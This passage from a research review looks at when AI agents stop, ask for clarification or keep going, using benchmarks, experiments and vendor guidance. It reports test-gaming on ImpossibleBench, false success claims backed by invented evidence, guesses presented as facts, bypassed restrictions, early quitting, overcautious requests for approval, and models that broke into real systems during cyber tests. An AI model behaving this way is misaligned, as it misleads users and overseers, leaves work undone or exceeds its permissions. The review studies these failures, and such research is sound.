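An agent that resolves four of five gaps by asking 50 questions has 80% recall but only 8% precision, which gives a score of 14.5%. The measure therefore penalises agents for guessing instead of asking and for asking too many questions.

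The table shows how many tasks each model solved in at least one of three attempts:

| Model | Database tasks: all facts given | Had to ask | Gaps resolved | Software tasks: all facts given | Had to ask | Gaps resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% |
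| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% |

The drop in solved tasks makes the models look worse at asking than they were, because a task counts as solved only if the agent resolves every gap. An agent with an independent 60% chance of resolving each of four gaps would resolve all four in 13% of attempts. The recall figures are a better measure, but they are still low. The GPT models seldom asked, while Gemini found more of the database gaps but asked broader questions.

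A missing requirement usually causes no error message. If an agent invents its own definition of a quick pit stop, its query still runs and returns a number. Careful inspection would help in such cases, but better recovery from visible errors would not. Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the database gaps when it could explore the database, but only 11% with just the task description.

Asking for help does not make up for every gap in an agent's instructions. *AM-Bench* (2026) estimates how much agents would gain if they received the information they request. When the goal was underspecified, success would rise by 15.3 percentage points. But agents did worse when a constraint was missing than when it was ambiguous, and answers would barely reduce that difference, which would remain at 33.6 points.

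None of these scores shows whether an agent asks for clarification at the right moment. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) points out that benchmarks of long tasks do not vary the timing of clarification, although a stopping rule has to determine that timing.

### False reports and unfinished work

Stopping is useful only if the agent honestly reports what it has done. In the failed terminal runs that Zhao and colleagues studied, 18% of agents gave up almost immediately after the point of no return, and 15% claimed success with invented evidence. An agent that cheats on *ImpossibleBench* also, in effect, gives a false report, because the tests pass and the user has no reason to look further.

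*Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), a summary of Anthropic's June 2026 system card, describes similar faults in everyday work. Anthropic examined 886 real sessions with Claude Mythos 5 and identified six recurring kinds of failure. The model skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort, presented guesses as facts, and bypassed restrictions instead of stopping to ask why they were there.

Current models also stop too early. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* warns that on long tasks the model sometimes ends its turn with work still to do. It may list what remains, offer to continue, or stop at an ordinary obstacle such as a timeout. This happens more often at lower effort settings, which make the model think less.

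The news article *Anthropic Denies Claude Sabotages Work* (Kowalski, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 quit without running an experiment in 63% of research tests, a figure it attributes to Anthropic's system card for the model. Without details of the tests, it is hard to tell whether the model gave up too soon or had a good reason to stop.

### Escalation of commitment

People often put more money or effort into a failing project because they have already invested in it. Psychologists call this escalation of commitment, which is almost the opposite of escalating a problem to someone else. Language models could have learned the habit from human writing.

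Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, gave OpenAI's o4-mini a classic test of commitment to a failing choice. The model played a financial executive who put $10 million into one of a company's two divisions, learned how that division did over the next five years, and then split another $20 million between the two. In the original experiment, people gave the first division the most money when they had chosen it themselves and it had done badly.

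The model did the reverse. It gave a failing division an average of $4.65 million when the model itself had made the first investment, and $5.18 million when a predecessor had. A successful division received about $14 million in both cases. When the model advised another executive who wanted to reinvest in a failing division, it never supported the plan in 500 trials.

Other settings produced very different results. When two copies of the model decided together as equals, they escalated in 99.2% of trials, compared with 46.2% when one was in charge and the other advised. In another experiment, the model played an executive who had championed a failing division for two decades and whose reputation and stock options depended on it. It gave that division 69% of the money on average. This may reflect skill at playing a role, since the prompt gave the character strong personal reasons to favour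 the division.

Results on sunk costs, money already spent that cannot be recovered, are also mixed. *CogBias* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Malberg and colleagues in which models recommended continuing failing projects when the prompt mentioned sunk costs. But *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) found no sunk-cost effect in gpt-oss-120B in any of twelve conditions with 160 answers each, and cites a recent test of eight models that found negligible effects.

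All of these experiments use written scenarios about investments. An agent that has spent forty steps on a faulty repair may continue because of copying or misdiagnosis rather than sunk-cost reasoning. The weak results for models acting alone suggest that sunk costs are not the main reason agents persist.

### What makes agents stop or continue

Instructions strongly affect how often models cheat. Zhong and colleagues compared four prompts on short programming problems with contradictory tests. GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time when the prompt told it to follow the specification and pass all the tests, and 1% of the time when the prompt told it to stop and explain any flaw in the tests. For o3, cheating fell from over 85% to 33%. The prompts made no significant difference on the original, solvable problems. The wording mattered less on the altered GitHub issues, where a looser prompt raised GPT-5's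 cheating rate from 54% to 66%.

Developers often instruct agents to persist. For Fable 5.2, Anthropic suggests adding a request to "be persistent" and not to stop while work remains. In 2025, Anthropic offered a sample prompt that told the model to be "as persistent and autonomous as possible", partly because models tended to wrap up early as they neared their context limit. An update to another coding agent's instructions, git.secluded.site's *chore*, added "Never stop mid-task" to instructions that already said "Don't ask questions".

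Such prompts correct early quitting but could make agents persist on impossible tasks when they should stop or ask for help. Agents can also be too cautious, and the guide for Fable 5.2 includes a section on agents that ask for unnecessary approvals or hold back routine work.

The harness also affects how agents behave. In the main *ImpossibleBench* tests, it required agents to complete a fixed number of turns and reported which tests had failed. Averaged over all models, allowing several submissions instead of one raised honest success on the original issues from 80% to 83%, but also cheating on the contradictory ones from 33% to 38%.

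The team then let agents end a run by submitting a request for human intervention. This cut cheating from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, but it helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less and slightly lowered performance on solvable tasks. The agents already had instructions to stop if the tests were wrong, so having a practical way to stop evidently helped. Anthropic's September 2026 assessment covers incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. It describes models that kept pursuing a task even when this could cause harm, including one that continued after it had been unable to abort.

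A harness can also take the decision to stop away from the agent. Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal* describes a feature in which the user sets a completion condition and a small separate model checks it after every turn. If the condition is not met, the agent starts another turn, unless the small model judges that the goal is impossible. This prevents the agent from quitting early on its own, but a mistake by the small model can now make it waste effort or stop too soon.

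A fixed limit on steps is simpler, but no single limit suits every task. In the invented example, the agent should stop after four failures if each try at a solvable task succeeds 60% of the time, but after nine if each try succeeds 10% of the time. A limit also ends the run without teaching the agent to explain what went wrong.

Training can improve the agent's own judgement. Trinh and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model using RL with a reward based on Ask-F1. The model asked better questions and solved more tasks, and training on one type of task also helped on the other. They conclude that the model learned to detect uncertainty it could not resolve by itself, not just rules for one kind of task. Length rewards, like the one Yeo and colleagues used, can also change when a model stops.

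### Whether pretraining is responsible

None of these studies varied the amount of failure in pretraining text and then measured when the model stopped or asked for help. Barkett and colleagues suggest that models may inherit escalation of commitment from human writing, but they did not test this.

The available evidence points more to later stages of training and to how developers set up agents than to pretraining. Fine-tuning for reasoning reduced abstention, RL improved help-seeking, and a prompt almost eliminated GPT-5's cheating on short problems. The prompt's effect, like the success of the word "Wait" in correcting errors, suggests that the model could already stop but needed a trigger. Pretraining may still influence what a model does without such a prompt.

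Researchers could use small models and puzzles, some of them unsolvable, to test whether leaving failed attempts out of pretraining data makes a model slower to give up. They would pretrain one model on complete records, including those of puzzles that a solver rightly abandoned, and another on the same amount of text from solved puzzles only. If the second model persisted longer on new unsolvable puzzles, the missing failures would be the likely cause. Fine-tuning it on a few abandoned attempts would then show whether later training can compensate for the missing failures.
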